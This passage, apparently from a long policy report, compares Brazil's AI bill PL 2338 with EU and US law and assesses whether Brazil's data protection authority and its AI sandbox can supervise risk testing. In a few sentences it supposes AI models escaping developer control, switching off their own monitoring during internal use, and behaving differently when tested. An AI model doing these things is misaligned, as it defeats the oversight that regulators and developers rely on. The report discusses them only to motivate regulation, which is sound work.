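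The amendment also helps industry's case for sectoral regulation. It moved machinery out of the Act's general high-risk rules and into machinery law, which the Commission has to update with equivalent AI requirements. This is close to what CNI wants for Brazilian industry, except that the EU requires the sectoral rules to protect people as well as the Act does.

### American law on AI

No federal law in the United States regulates AI in general, but older laws still apply to it. An employer that uses a biased hiring tool can be liable under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, just as if a biased manager had read the CVs. However, federal law doesn't generally require anyone to test an AI tool before using it.

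Several US states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue over $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model by the time they release it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers cases where a model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

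California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who raise concerns. It lets developers choose their own tests and doesn't require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

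Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk decisions, such as hiring and lending, came closest to PL 2338. It required deployers to carry out yearly impact assessments and give people a chance to appeal to a human. The legislature delayed the law until June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, due to start in January 2027, keeps duties to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review, but drops the compulsory impact assessments. This suggests the assessment duty was hard to defend politically. It is little evidence of whether the duty would have worked, since nobody ever had to comply.

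The US Congress is considering stronger rules for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

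The White House has tried to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override many of those laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress removes them. The US had almost no AI rules in 2024. It now has some for frontier models, but still almost none for most hiring tools.

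### The CV-ranking tool under the three systems

Suppose the São Paulo software company sells its CV-ranking tool to supermarkets in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

In Brazil, both the software company and the supermarket would have to do an impact assessment, using methods they choose. In Germany, from December 2027, the software company would have most of the duties. It would have to set thresholds, test against them, check its data, write technical documentation, declare that the tool complies and register it. The German supermarket would have to follow the instructions, put a trained person in charge of oversight, keep logs for at least six months, and inform both applicants and workers' representatives. It wouldn't have to do its own impact assessment.

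In most American states, neither company would have to test anything in advance, although New York City requires a bias audit of some tools. The pressure to test comes from lawsuits. In 2023 Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday's hiring software, sued Workday for discrimination. In 2025 a federal judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Such lawsuits give developers a strong reason to test their products, but also a reason to worry about how opposing lawyers will use the results.

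The systems differ most in the rights they give an applicant whom the tool rejects. In Brazil she could ask for an explanation, challenge the result and have a person review it. Zanatta and Rielli add that the explanation would have to be free, in simple language and within a reasonable time, though companies could still withhold trade secrets. In Germany she could get an explanation of the tool's role in the decision if the decision significantly affected her. The GDPR gives her a right to human intervention only when a decision is fully automated. In 2023, however, the EU's top court ruled that a credit score can count as a fully automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A CV ranking might count too if the recruiter rarely looks past the top 20. In most American states she would have to sue before she could see how the tool had scored anyone.

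### A frontier model under the three systems

Now suppose an American company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both the European and Californian thresholds. Suppose also that, like the model in the earlier biological trial, it helps a great deal without safeguards and very little with them.

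In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risk and keep the authorities informed. Documenting how much the model helped without safeguards wouldn't exempt the developer from adding them. If it skipped them, the Commission could order it to reduce the risk or restrict the model's sale. In California, the developer would have to publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessment. It would also have to apply any safeguards the framework promised above a certain level of risk, but the state doesn't set that level. In Illinois, an auditor would check the developer's work from 2028.

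Under Brazil's bill, a developer would have to document its tests and the remaining risks only if the developer itself had decided that the model posed a systemic risk. Neither the bill nor EU or US law sets a score above which a developer can't release a model.

A bigger difference is that the Brazilian duties begin only when the developer offers the model commercially, while California's also cover internal use before release. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. If a model started switching off its monitoring during internal use, a Californian official might learn of it, but a Brazilian regulator would have no right to know until the model went on sale.

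### Whether the bill copies the EU Act

The bill's basic design is European. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts AI by the risk of its use and exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task. *Brazil’s AI Act*, a comparison by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, calls the Brazilian framework heavily inspired by the European one. But the commission of jurists finished its draft in December 2022, a year and a half before the EU published its final Act, so it could have borrowed only from European drafts.

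The Brazilian bill and the European Act have since diverged. The bill does not include the European conformity assessment for high-risk systems, in which a developer formally declares that its product meets the Act's requirements. It does include payments to rights holders and a rule on reversing the burden of proof, which the European Act lacks. Barbieri Advogados consider the chapter on individual rights Brazil's most distinctive addition, because Europe mostly regulates companies and leaves individual rights to data protection law. This is broadly right but somewhat overstates the contrast, since the European Act also contains a right to an explanation.

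The bans also differ. Europe bans untargeted collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases, which Brazil's list doesn't mention. Brazil would ban autonomous weapons outside national defence, which the European Act doesn't address. Europe's new ban on sexual images covers non-consenting adults as well as children. It applies even to a generator whose maker never intended such images, if they are a foreseeable result and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards. The Coalizão wants to solve the same problem in Brazil by deleting the word "purpose". The European wording would be a better model because it would cover careless companies but not a company whose reasonable safeguards were defeated by a determined user.

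"Copy of EU law" is a poor description of the current bill. It fit the 2023 version better, because that version had more of the EU's detailed requirements for testing and data, which the Senate later removed.

### Whether the bill is stricter

The European Act is stricter for developers of high-risk products. It requires thresholds, representative data, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, and it allows much larger fines. For breaking a high-risk duty, a company with €10 billion in worldwide revenue, €500 million of it in Brazil, could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the EU, or €300 million. Brazil's limit is 2% of the company's Brazilian revenue, or €10 million.

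Brazil would be stricter for ordinary deployers. A private employer would have to assess how the system affects people's rights, and a rejected applicant could demand a human review even if a recruiter had made the final choice. This only partly supports CNI's worry about small companies, because most small companies that use AI don't use it for anything on the high-risk list. For AI developers, the copyright payments could easily cost more than all the testing duties combined, and neither the European Act nor US federal law requires similar payments.

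PL 2338 is stricter than US law on hiring, welfare and other everyday decisions, but in most respects weaker on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A company choosing where to operate purely on regulation would have a reason to prefer Texas to Brazil for its hiring software, but much less reason to prefer California to Brazil for a frontier model.

The EU requires more of developers than Brazil's bill would, but it doesn't yet enforce its high-risk duties, so a Brazilian law that took effect quickly could briefly be the stricter of the two. That seems unlikely, because the bill hasn't passed the Chamber, and Barbieri Advogados estimated that meaningful enforcement might not begin until 2030 or later even if Congress had approved the law in 2026.

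### Whether one set of tests could satisfy everyone

A company that sells in several countries would prefer to test once, and Barbieri Advogados thinks a compliance programme built for the EU would cover most of what Brazil requires. The CV-ranking example supports this. A report with selection rates, a threshold chosen in advance and the results before and after the correction would meet most of the European testing duty and supply the evidence of effectiveness that a Brazilian impact assessment needs. It might also help the company's defence in an American court. A minimal Brazilian assessment, however, would fall well short of the European requirements.

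The company's testing method would transfer to other countries better than its results. European law requires data that reflects the place where customers will use the system. A tool that treats men and women equally in São Paulo might not do so in Germany, where people take different lengths of parental leave and describe it differently on their CVs. The company could reuse its code, metrics and report template, but it would need new job applications from each country. It would also have to change the racial categories, because *pardo*, the Brazilian census term for people of mixed ancestry, has no German or American equivalent.

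Tests of frontier models should transfer more easily. A dangerous virus is equally dangerous everywhere, so a test of whether a model helps people make one doesn't need repeating in Brazil. Safeguards, however, may work less well in Portuguese. As a hypothetical example, a model that refused 98% of dangerous requests in English but only 90% in Portuguese would give five times as many harmful answers in Portuguese. A Brazilian regulator could sensibly accept an American or European report on the model's capabilities and ask for extra tests of its safeguards in Portuguese.

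Sharing test results across borders requires legal permission as well as good tests. The EU can let testing organisations from other countries act as notified bodies, but only if it has an agreement with the country and the organisations meet EU standards. The Brazilian draft lets regulators accredit outside organisations, so the regulators could write rules for accepting foreign reports. Brazil could then overlook risks that the foreign tests didn't cover. For example, if an American developer tested only for catastrophic risks, a Brazilian regulator that accepted its report as complete would learn nothing about discrimination.

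### Whether US trade pressure has touched the bill

In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. In his letter to Lula, he complained mainly about the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro and about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. That month the US Trade Representative also opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. The investigation covered digital trade, among other subjects. In August Trump threatened tariffs on any country whose digital rules discriminated against American technology companies.

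PL 2338 could plausibly fall into that category, since most of the developers who would have to pay for training data are American. But it's hard to show that the threat has changed the bill. The reasons Lins reported for the postponement in June 2026 are enough to explain most of the delay, and none of them concerned Washington, though a politician might not want to admit one that did.

The big-tech competition bill is better evidence of whether American pressure is holding up PL 2338. It affects large American platforms more directly, and the Chamber passed it anyway in December 2026. If American pressure couldn't stop that bill, it probably isn't the main thing stopping this one. It could still influence particular clauses, most likely the copyright payments, which would cost American companies the most and already divide the Chamber. The duty to test a hiring tool would fall largely on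 Brazilian employers and their suppliers, so Washington has much less reason to object to it.

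## Whether Brazil's regulators can supervise the duties

Under PL 2338, regulators would decide how companies must carry out impact assessments, what companies have to publish and which duties they can skip. Regulators would then have to identify the companies that ignored the rules. The ANPD, which would coordinate this work, has already made Meta and other large companies change how they use Brazilians' data. But it has never had to review thousands of technical documents to find the inadequate ones, and the government's complementary bill gives it no extra staff to do so.

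### How the SIA would divide the work

During 2024 the Senate dropped the idea of a single authority to enforce the AI law. Zanatta and Rielli report that businesses in several industries had wanted to avoid concentrating power in a new agency. The data protection authority's own proposal, ANPD (2024), also favoured a hybrid system in which sectoral regulators would keep their powers under a central coordinator. It described the ANPD as the most suitable body for that role, but the ANPD had an interest in the outcome.

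Under the Senate text, the ANPD would write binding general rules on subjects such as impact assessments and incident reports. Sectoral regulators would write the detailed rules for their own industries and enforce them. Two other bodies would support them: the CRIA, a permanent forum for cooperation between regulators and civil society, and the CECIA, a committee of scientists and other experts. The executive would decide by decree which regulators belong to this system.

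If an activity has no regulator, the ANPD does all the supervision. Without this power, nobody would supervise a supermarket's CV-ranking tool, for example. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus tried to delete the power because they thought it gave the ANPD too much control. Gomes kept it, saying it only filled a gap.

### When two regulators claim the same system

Suppose a bank uses the CV-ranking tool to hire cashiers. The Central Bank supervises banks but has little reason to study their hiring software. The ANPD covers activities without a sectoral regulator, and banking has one. Each regulator could reasonably say that the other was responsible for the tool.

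A hospital's scan-reading software could have too many regulators. Anvisa approves medical software and the ANPD protects patients' data, so both might investigate the same mistake. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion that Data Privacy Brasil commissioned, Palma (2025) writes that companies sometimes have to defend themselves in several proceedings over the same facts, and that regulators can reach contradictory decisions. Palma describes both problems as familiar in Brazilian government.

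The ANPD would coordinate the other regulators but not be their superior. The Senate text lets them sign agreements to divide the work, and it often requires the ANPD to act "in collaboration" with the rest of the SIA. Palma asks what that phrase would mean if, for example, the ANPD wanted to relax the duties on general-purpose models and a sectoral regulator objected. She concludes that the other regulators have a right to give their opinion but not a veto. That seems sensible, since very few rules would pass if any one of a dozen agencies could block them.

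The bill doesn't say who decides if the regulators can't agree, but Brazil's 2015 mediation law covers legal disputes between federal bodies. The Attorney General's office first tries to broker a settlement, and the Attorney General decides if that fails. This procedure could settle whether the Central Bank or the ANPD was responsible for the bank's hiring tool, but a rejected applicant might have to wait for the dispute to end before either agency looked at her complaint.

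Palma recommends a shared calendar of planned AI rules, joint decisions and a procedure for resolving disputes. Brazilian law has allowed public bodies to make "coordinated decisions" since 2021, but not in cases about penalties, so these decisions would help regulators write rules more than enforce them. The Chamber could add a simpler default, requiring the first regulator to receive a complaint to handle it until the regulators agree otherwise.

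Palma also warns that companies may seek out the most convenient regulator. The risk is greatest where the bill gives the ANPD and sectoral regulators the same power to make rules, as it does for regulatory sandboxes.

### Why Congress could not create the system itself

Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may introduce certain bills, including those that create federal bodies or change what they do. If a senator introduces such a bill, courts can strike down the resulting law for a *vício de iniciativa*, a defect in who introduced it. The Supreme Court has held that the president's signature does not cure the defect.

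A senator proposed PL 2338, which gives the ANPD a large new job and sets up two new bodies. Barbieri Advogados say the bill may therefore be defective, partly because of the public spending involved. Spending alone probably doesn't make it defective, because the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to pass laws that cost the government money as long as they don't reorganise the government or change its agencies' functions. The duties on companies would not have this defect, but a company facing a large fine could argue that the ANPD had no valid power to impose it.

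The same thing happened to the LGPD, Brazil's 2018 data protection law. Congress included a data protection authority in the law, but President Michel Temer vetoed that part because Congress could not create one on its own initiative. He then created the authority, the ANPD, through a provisional measure that December. Its first directors did not take office until November 2020, more than two years after the law was enacted.

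This time the government has acted before the law passes. Its complementary bill reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025 as PL 6237/2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. CGI.br (2026) says the government wanted to avoid the constitutional defect.

### What the government's bill would change

*Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), a request for a legal opinion from the Brazilian Bar Institute, reproduces the bill and the ministers' explanation of it. The bill supplies the right signature for the Senate's arrangement and also changes the arrangement itself.

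| | Senate text | Government's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the system | The ANPD coordinates | A new council, the CBIA, made up of up to five ministers and the head of the ANPD |
| General rules | The ANPD | The ANPD, following the council's guidelines |
| Rules for one industry | Its sectoral regulator | Its sectoral regulator, also following the council's guidelines |
| Activities with no regulator | The ANPD | The ANPD |
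| Audits of high-risk systems | The ANPD | Each sectoral regulator in its own industry; the ANPD where there is none |
| CRIA | A forum for cooperation between regulators and civil society | An advisory committee of civil society, businesses and people affected by AI |
| New staff or funding | None | None |

The new council would put politicians above the regulators. It could not decide individual cases, but it would approve guidelines for AI regulation, which regulators would have to follow when relaxing or waiving companies' duties. Elected governments have a fair claim to set priorities, but ministries also use AI, for example to decide who gets welfare, so ministers could end up writing guidelines for the agencies that supervise their own ministries. In 2024 the economic ministries reportedly wanted wider exemptions than the Senate did, and the council would give them a permanent way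 to request such exemptions.

The audit rules in the government's bill would weaken the ANPD's role as a backstop. Gomes's draft lets the ANPD audit any high-risk system, but the government's bill lets it do so on its own only in activities without a sectoral regulator. It could still join another regulator's investigation and use its separate powers under the LGPD. If the Central Bank did not investigate a bank's AI, however, the ANPD could not order an audit on its own under the AI law.

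No sectoral regulator has a guaranteed seat on the council, and the CRIA would become a committee of outsiders. Anatel, Anvisa and the Central Bank would therefore have no standing forum for resolving disagreements. Regulators must consult each other before making general rules or adding high-risk uses, but the replies are not binding. CGI.br welcomes the mix of participants and wants a seat on the CRIA.

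One addition would let regulators designate a general-purpose model on the market as having "material relevance", which could help because its developer would no longer be the only one to judge its importance. But the bill doesn't define the phrase or attach any duties to it. Sectoral regulators could also require a qualified professional to take technical responsibility for a high-risk system before it goes on sale, much as an engineer signs off a building.

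The government seems to have written the bill to be merged with PL 2338. It requires the ANPD to make rules for the obligations "in this Law", including impact assessments, but it doesn't require anyone to do an assessment. If Congress passed it alone, Brazil would have a system for supervising AI but very few obligations for regulators to enforce.

### What the ANPD has to work with

The ANPD began as part of the president's office and became a separate body in 2022. A provisional measure made it a full regulatory agency in September 2025, and Congress confirmed the measure in February 2026. Its legal status is now similar to that of Anatel and Anvisa. The measure also created 200 posts for data protection specialists, which the agency has to fill through public examinations.

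Those specialists already have plenty of other work. On the day the government issued the measure, President Lula also signed Law 15,211/2025. To protect children online, the law requires services they are likely to use to offer parental controls and, in some cases, to check users' ages reliably. It has been in force since March 2026, and the ANPD writes the detailed rules and enforces them. *Senado avança com projeto que amplia poderes da ANPD para fiscalizar vazamentos* (Coutinho, 2026) reports that in June a Senate committee also backed a bill that spells out the ANPD's power to inspect security measures and punish companies after data leaks.

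Barbieri Advogados describe the ANPD's technical staff as limited and its budget as far below those of European authorities, though they give no figures. Britain's data protection regulator employs more than 1,000 people in a country of about 69 million. At the same ratio, the ANPD would need more than 3,000 employees for Brazil's population of about 213 million.

That comparison is a little unfair to Brazil, because the British regulator also handles complaints about freedom of information and gets most of its data protection funding from fees that organisations pay. But it doesn't have to administer a general AI law. The ANPD would have to deal with both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, which the EU divides between authorities. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and its main supervisory task is general-purpose models. National authorities in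 the 27 member states are responsible for most high-risk systems, including hiring tools.

The number of staff the ANPD needs depends on how much it checks. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5,000 companies each submit one assessment a year, and a specialist needs three days to read one properly. Reading them all would take 15,000 working days, or about 68 people working 220 days each. Reading one in ten would take seven people. If the agency also tested 50 systems itself, at 60 days each, it would need another 14 people.

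On these assumptions, a team of 21 could run a decent programme of spot checks. These would probably also deter careless companies better than a quick look at every document, because each company would know that inspectors would read its assessment properly if they picked it. The 200 new posts could cover such a team, but only if the ANPD kept it from being drawn into work on children's safety and data leaks, which produce more complaints. Even then, having few documents to check does not guarantee that inspectors will read them carefully, as New York City's review of its employers' audits showed.

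### What the ANPD has done with its powers

The ANPD issued its first fine in July 2023, ordering Telekall, a very small company that had offered lists of WhatsApp contacts for election campaigning, to pay R$14,400. The ANPD had been able to impose penalties under the LGPD since August 2021, but it did not publish its method for calculating fines until February 2023.

PL 2338 could produce a similar delay. Article 50 of Gomes's draft requires the ANPD to hold a public consultation, analyse the likely effects and publish a method for calculating penalties. These steps protect companies from arbitrary fines, but if the ANPD starts them only after the law passes, it could again be unable to fully enforce the duties in the law's first years.

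The agency has been quicker when ordering companies to stop something. On 2 July 2024, six days after Meta's new privacy policy took effect, it suspended the company's AI training on Brazilians' posts and threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day. It objected that Meta had not explained the change clearly, had made it too hard to refuse, and had not properly protected children. Before it could resume training, Meta had to agree to notify users, make it easier to object, and exclude the data of under-18s for the time being.

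When Meta gave in, it was preparing to launch its AI assistant in Brazil, a huge market for WhatsApp, and it needed the ANPD's cooperation. The fine can't have been the main reason, because at R$50,000 a day it would have come to about R$18 million in a year, which Meta earned worldwide in less than 15 minutes in 2024. In January 2025 the agency also ordered the company behind World, formerly Worldcoin, to stop paying Brazilians for scans of their irises.

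These cases are good evidence that the ANPD can confront a large foreign company, but only weak evidence that it could supervise risk testing. Meta had announced its policy publicly, so the ANPD could see the faults by reading it and trying the objection form, without measuring what the model did. To find bias in the CV-ranking tool, the ANPD would need applicants' data, a suitable test and someone who noticed that the first 40 applications were too few.

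The Meta case also ended in a settlement, which is common in Brazil. Palma writes that regulators detect few violations and collect very little of the fines they impose, so many negotiate commitments instead. PL 2338 also allows such settlements. If a hiring tool were faulty, a settlement that required the company to fix it and publish the new test results would probably help applicants more than a fine the company spent years contesting.

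### What other regulators already require

Sectoral regulators have not waited for Congress. The table shows the rules closest to risk testing.

| Regulator | Rule | Does it require testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Anvisa (health products) | 2022 rules on software as a medical device | Yes, makers must validate the software |
| Federal Council of Medicine | Resolution 2,454/2026 | It covers auditing and monitoring, but seems to leave the method to institutions |
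| Central Bank | Rules on banks' own models for calculating capital | Yes, but for risk to the bank |
| Securities commission (CVM) | Rules on automated investment advice | No, but firms must let the CVM inspect the source code |
| Anatel (telecommunications) | Resolution 777/2025 | No, it sets out principles |

Anvisa's rules are the most demanding of these for developers. A company that wants to sell diagnostic software must show that the software works as intended and, if it uses AI, describe the training and validation data. PL 2338 would add questions about fundamental rights, such as whether the software misses more tumours in Black patients, but Anvisa would already have much of the evidence.

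The Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates doctors, approved its resolution on AI in February 2026. According to TozziniFreire, the resolution has applied since 26 August. Doctors must keep the final say over diagnosis and treatment, and an AI system must not tell a patient a diagnosis directly. Hospitals and clinics that develop or buy AI need internal processes to ensure that it is safe. However, the council may not count as a sectoral regulator under PL 2338, because the bill defines these as federal executive bodies and the council is a professional body. The decree setting up the SIA would have to settle whether it counts.

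Banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must validate the models and get the Central Bank's approval, so the Central Bank has experience checking statistical models. But those checks test whether the bank has underestimated its losses. A lending model could predict losses accurately and still turn down Black applicants who would have repaid.

Anatel's resolution lists eight principles for AI in telecommunications, including reliability, non-discrimination and transparency. They are binding, but a phone company could conclude that its fraud detector was fair without measuring anything. The CVM's Resolution 246, from July 2026, sets up a technology division inside the commission. This may help the commission supervise AI, but the resolution doesn't directly require investment firms to do anything.

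### Whether sector knowledge makes up for uneven rules

Palma argues that no single agency could understand AI in dams, clinical tests and motorway traffic, and that one very powerful regulator would be easier for industry to capture. The existing rules support her first argument. Anvisa is already familiar with validation studies, and it would make little sense for the ANPD to build the same expertise. Her second argument is weaker, because a sectoral regulator deals with the same few companies every week and may be easier to capture than a general one.

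The existing rules are also uneven. A maker of diagnostic software must validate it, a phone company must respect eight principles, and a recruiter has no AI rules to follow. Differences in danger explain some of this, but recruitment lacks rules because it has no regulator, even though a rejected applicant can lose a year's income. Regulators also vary in ability. Palma considers Anatel fully capable of regulating AI and notes that others are still building their expertise.

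The TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, has examined the risks to the country's AI strategy, including risks from regulation itself. Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records that the Senate committee received the court's ruling that April. A Senado Federal committee report that June summarised the court's position as support for flexible, agile regulation that could keep up with the technology and encourage responsible innovation.

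That fits the Senate's decision to leave most of the detail to regulators, but it also means that a shortage of staff would do more harm. Companies can read what a detailed law requires, so it can work reasonably well even with a slow regulator, but under a flexible law they have to wait for the regulator to tell them what to do.

The best compromise is probably for the ANPD to set a short common minimum for every impact assessment, and for sectoral regulators to add tests that suit their industries. Anvisa could then ask about missed tumours and the Central Bank about rejected borrowers. The Senate text already allows this. The Chamber would mainly need to keep the ANPD's power to audit in every sector, so that an inactive regulator does not leave its industry unchecked. The government would also need to budget for staff to carry out the audits.

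## Whether Brazil can test AI systems itself

If an inspector doubts a company's figures, someone has to run the test again, and who in Brazil could do that depends on the test. A statistician with a set of job applications can check a hiring tool for bias. Checking whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon requires virologists, and the chatbot's developer has to give them access.

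| Subject of the test | Data | Computing power | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished product in its setting, such as a hiring tool's bias or a scan reader's accuracy | Records of Brazilian applicants or patients | Usually an ordinary server | The product, preferably with its scores and logs | Statistics, and knowledge of the job or the illness |
| A language model in Brazilian Portuguese | Hundreds of prompts that Brazilians have written or adapted | One or a few graphics processors, or a paid connection to a closed model | The model's answers | Engineers, and native speakers to grade the answers |
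| A frontier model's dangerous capabilities | Sensitive tasks in biology and computer security | Much more, because the model repeats long tasks many times | The model before release, with its safeguards off | Virologists, security specialists, and people who can tell when a model behaves differently under test |

Brazilian researchers already test products and Portuguese-language models on a small scale. Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder, mainly because the developers are abroad and decide who gets access to their systems.

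### The ANPD's sandbox

The ANPD's regulatory sandbox is the closest thing to a trial run of PL 2338's testing duties. The agency launched it in June 2025 for up to three participants over 20 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority launched regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025* lists only six applicants that passed the selection. Prevvine, one of the eventual participants, came fourth, a tenth of a point behind IA Greenworld, which presumably dropped out.

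Prevvine makes STAIDOC, a set of medical language models for Brazil. Synapse AI makes Trajetto, which uses live data to manage the flow of passengers on railways. Metatext makes Guardion.AI, a security product for companies that use generative AI and AI agents. The University of São Paulo's AI centre, CIAAM, does the technical work.

ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem* sets out six cycles of testing. In all but the first, the companies describe their products, CIAAM tests them, and specialists write opinions that shape the next cycle. The testers compare what a company says with its documents, its technical records and the test results. They also record whether each safeguard is working, under way, planned or unproven. Regulators could require the same record in their rules for impact assessments, because it would stop a company from presenting a plan as a safeguard.

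For Prevvine's product, CIAAM uses HarpIA, an open-source tool that University of São Paulo researchers built for evaluating language models. One part of HarpIA runs automatic tests. Another shows a model's answers to human graders through Moodle, an online course platform, and saves every prompt, answer and judgement, so anyone who doubts a judgement can check which answer the grader read.

The company must tell the testers before it updates its product during a round of HarpIA tests, and an update may mean they have to start again. The rule is sensible but would be hard to apply outside a sandbox, because many products run on another company's model, which can change suddenly. A regulator might finish testing a medical chatbot after the version it tested had been replaced.

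The first cycle began on 18 March 2026, and the ANPD published its report, the *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*, on 2 July. The cycle was only for preparation, so the report contains no test results, but it is a useful record of how long preparation takes. The team needed three rounds of adjustments to connect HarpIA to Prevvine's system. For Synapse, it set aside a computer, built a secure connection and agreed on the days and hours when data could pass through it. Metatext had to narrow its plan, and the testers had not yet chosen a method for its product.

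Metatext's narrower plan focuses on transparency and on whether bank customers' data stays anonymous. Those are reasonable subjects for a data protection authority, but banks buy security products to stop attacks, and the sandbox may never show how well Guardion.AI does that.

This work took more than a month, even though the companies had volunteered. A regulator that had to test an unwilling company's hiring tool would probably wait longer for its first result.

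### What the second cycle found

*Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ANPD's 38-page report on the second cycle, in which testers gave scores out of 100 using a framework based on UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. The stated minimum for staying in the sandbox was 50. Synapse scored 45, but the ANPD let it continue with conditions.

That decision is easier to defend in a sandbox than on the market, because expelling Synapse would have ended the supervision without fixing the product. But the next company won't worry much about a minimum that the regulator waives this early.

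Prevvine had given itself 89 points in the first cycle, but its score fell to 60 when outside reviewers applied the same framework. This is only one company, and the reviewers may have been strict, but it is the most direct Brazilian evidence so far on self-assessment, which PL 2338 relies on almost everywhere. If Synapse had overrated itself by the same 29 points, it would have scored 74, a comfortable pass, instead of a failing 45.

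The reviewers also rejected Prevvine's claim that it had anonymised some data. They decided that Prevvine had only pseudonymised the data, which means replacing names with codes that someone could still trace back to a person. The LGPD still applies to pseudonymised data, but not to anonymised data. A regulator relying on Prevvine's own paperwork might have accepted the claim.

The scores are a weaker measure of how the products behave. The framework gives 20 points for dignity and fundamental rights, 15 each for governance, impact assessment, fairness, and transparency, and 10 each for technical security and proportionality. A product that scored zero for both fairness and technical security could still get 75 out of 100 with full marks for everything else. A separate minimum for each subject would prevent this.

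The sandbox's timetable looks tight. TozziniFreire expected it to run until December 2026, and in September *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reported that the ANPD hoped to publish the complete results by the end of October. But on 10 October Rijo was still describing the second of six cycles, with re-identification controls left for the third.

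The ANPD is also setting up its own AI centre, and Lobato reports that the agency's innovation team grew from 17 people in April to 43. These changes could make the agency less dependent on one university. Its next sandbox, planned for 2027, will deal with the law protecting children online, so it probably won't give the agency practice with hiring tools or credit scoring.

### What three volunteers can and cannot show

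The sandbox can show which documents a tester needs, which questions companies misunderstand and how long it takes to build a secure connection. It can also show that a fault exists, as it did with Prevvine's data.

Testing three products can't show how common faults are. If the ANPD had picked the three at random and 63% of products on the market were faulty, there would still be a 5% chance that all three were good (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). So even if all three had passed every test, faults could be common. The companies also volunteered rather than being picked at random, and a company with something to hide probably wouldn't volunteer.

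The same arithmetic applies to the questions that testers put to a product. Under the plan for Prevvine, five health professionals from different parts of Brazil would write 30 prompts each, for a total of 150. If none of the 150 answers was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 2%, using the same 5% standard. At that rate, a chatbot that answered 10,000 medical questions a day would give about 200 dangerous answers. Five testers will find a common fault quickly, but they would need thousands of prompts to rule out a rare one with confidence.

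The sandbox also took many people. The ANPD's methodology lists 23 outside contributors: 13 from CIAAM, three from the HarpIA team, two international consultants and five health professionals. Most presumably work on it part-time, but that is still nearly eight people per product. Of the eight CIAAM researchers below team leader, six work on regulation and two on the technology.

None of the three companies makes a frontier model or sells software for recruitment, credit or policing. Most of the argument about discrimination is about those three uses.

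### Who else could test

Universities are the obvious candidates to test AI systems because they have statisticians, doctors and computer scientists in the same place. They also have less reason than commercial auditors to please the company whose system they are testing. But academics get promoted for new research, not for repeatedly testing similar products such as hiring tools. Universities could develop the testing methods, as the University of São Paulo did with HarpIA, and leave the routine testing to others.

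Private auditors could do much of that routine work, though the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. New York's audits show how poorly this can work when the rules are vague. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which an official body checks the testers, including their staff, methods and equipment, before anyone relies on their results.

Inmetro, Brazil's national metrology institute, already accredits testing laboratories and certification bodies for many kinds of products. Article 34 of the draft lets AI regulators accredit outside organisations, and building on Inmetro's system would be cheaper than starting another. A laboratory can check the lead in a toy's paint against a legal limit, but PL 2338 sets no limit for bias in a hiring tool. Regulators would still have to decide which selection rates are acceptable, even if Inmetro confirmed that a laboratory calculates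 them correctly.

ABNT, the Brazilian standards body, could help fill that gap. It publishes Brazilian versions of international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations should manage AI. A certificate under that standard shows that a company has procedures for dealing with AI risks, but not that a particular product works. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept it in place of a test.

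Health is further ahead. In May 2026 the Brazilian health informatics society (SBIS) published *Lista de Requisitos Tecnicos para Certificacao de Aplicacoes de Inteligencia Artificial*, a list of requirements for certifying medical AI. It covers training data quality, transparency to users and continuous monitoring, as well as basics such as identifying the right patient and keeping clinical records intact. A chatbot that gave good advice but filed it under the wrong patient would still be dangerous, and testing only the language model would not reveal the error.

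### Tests in Brazilian Portuguese

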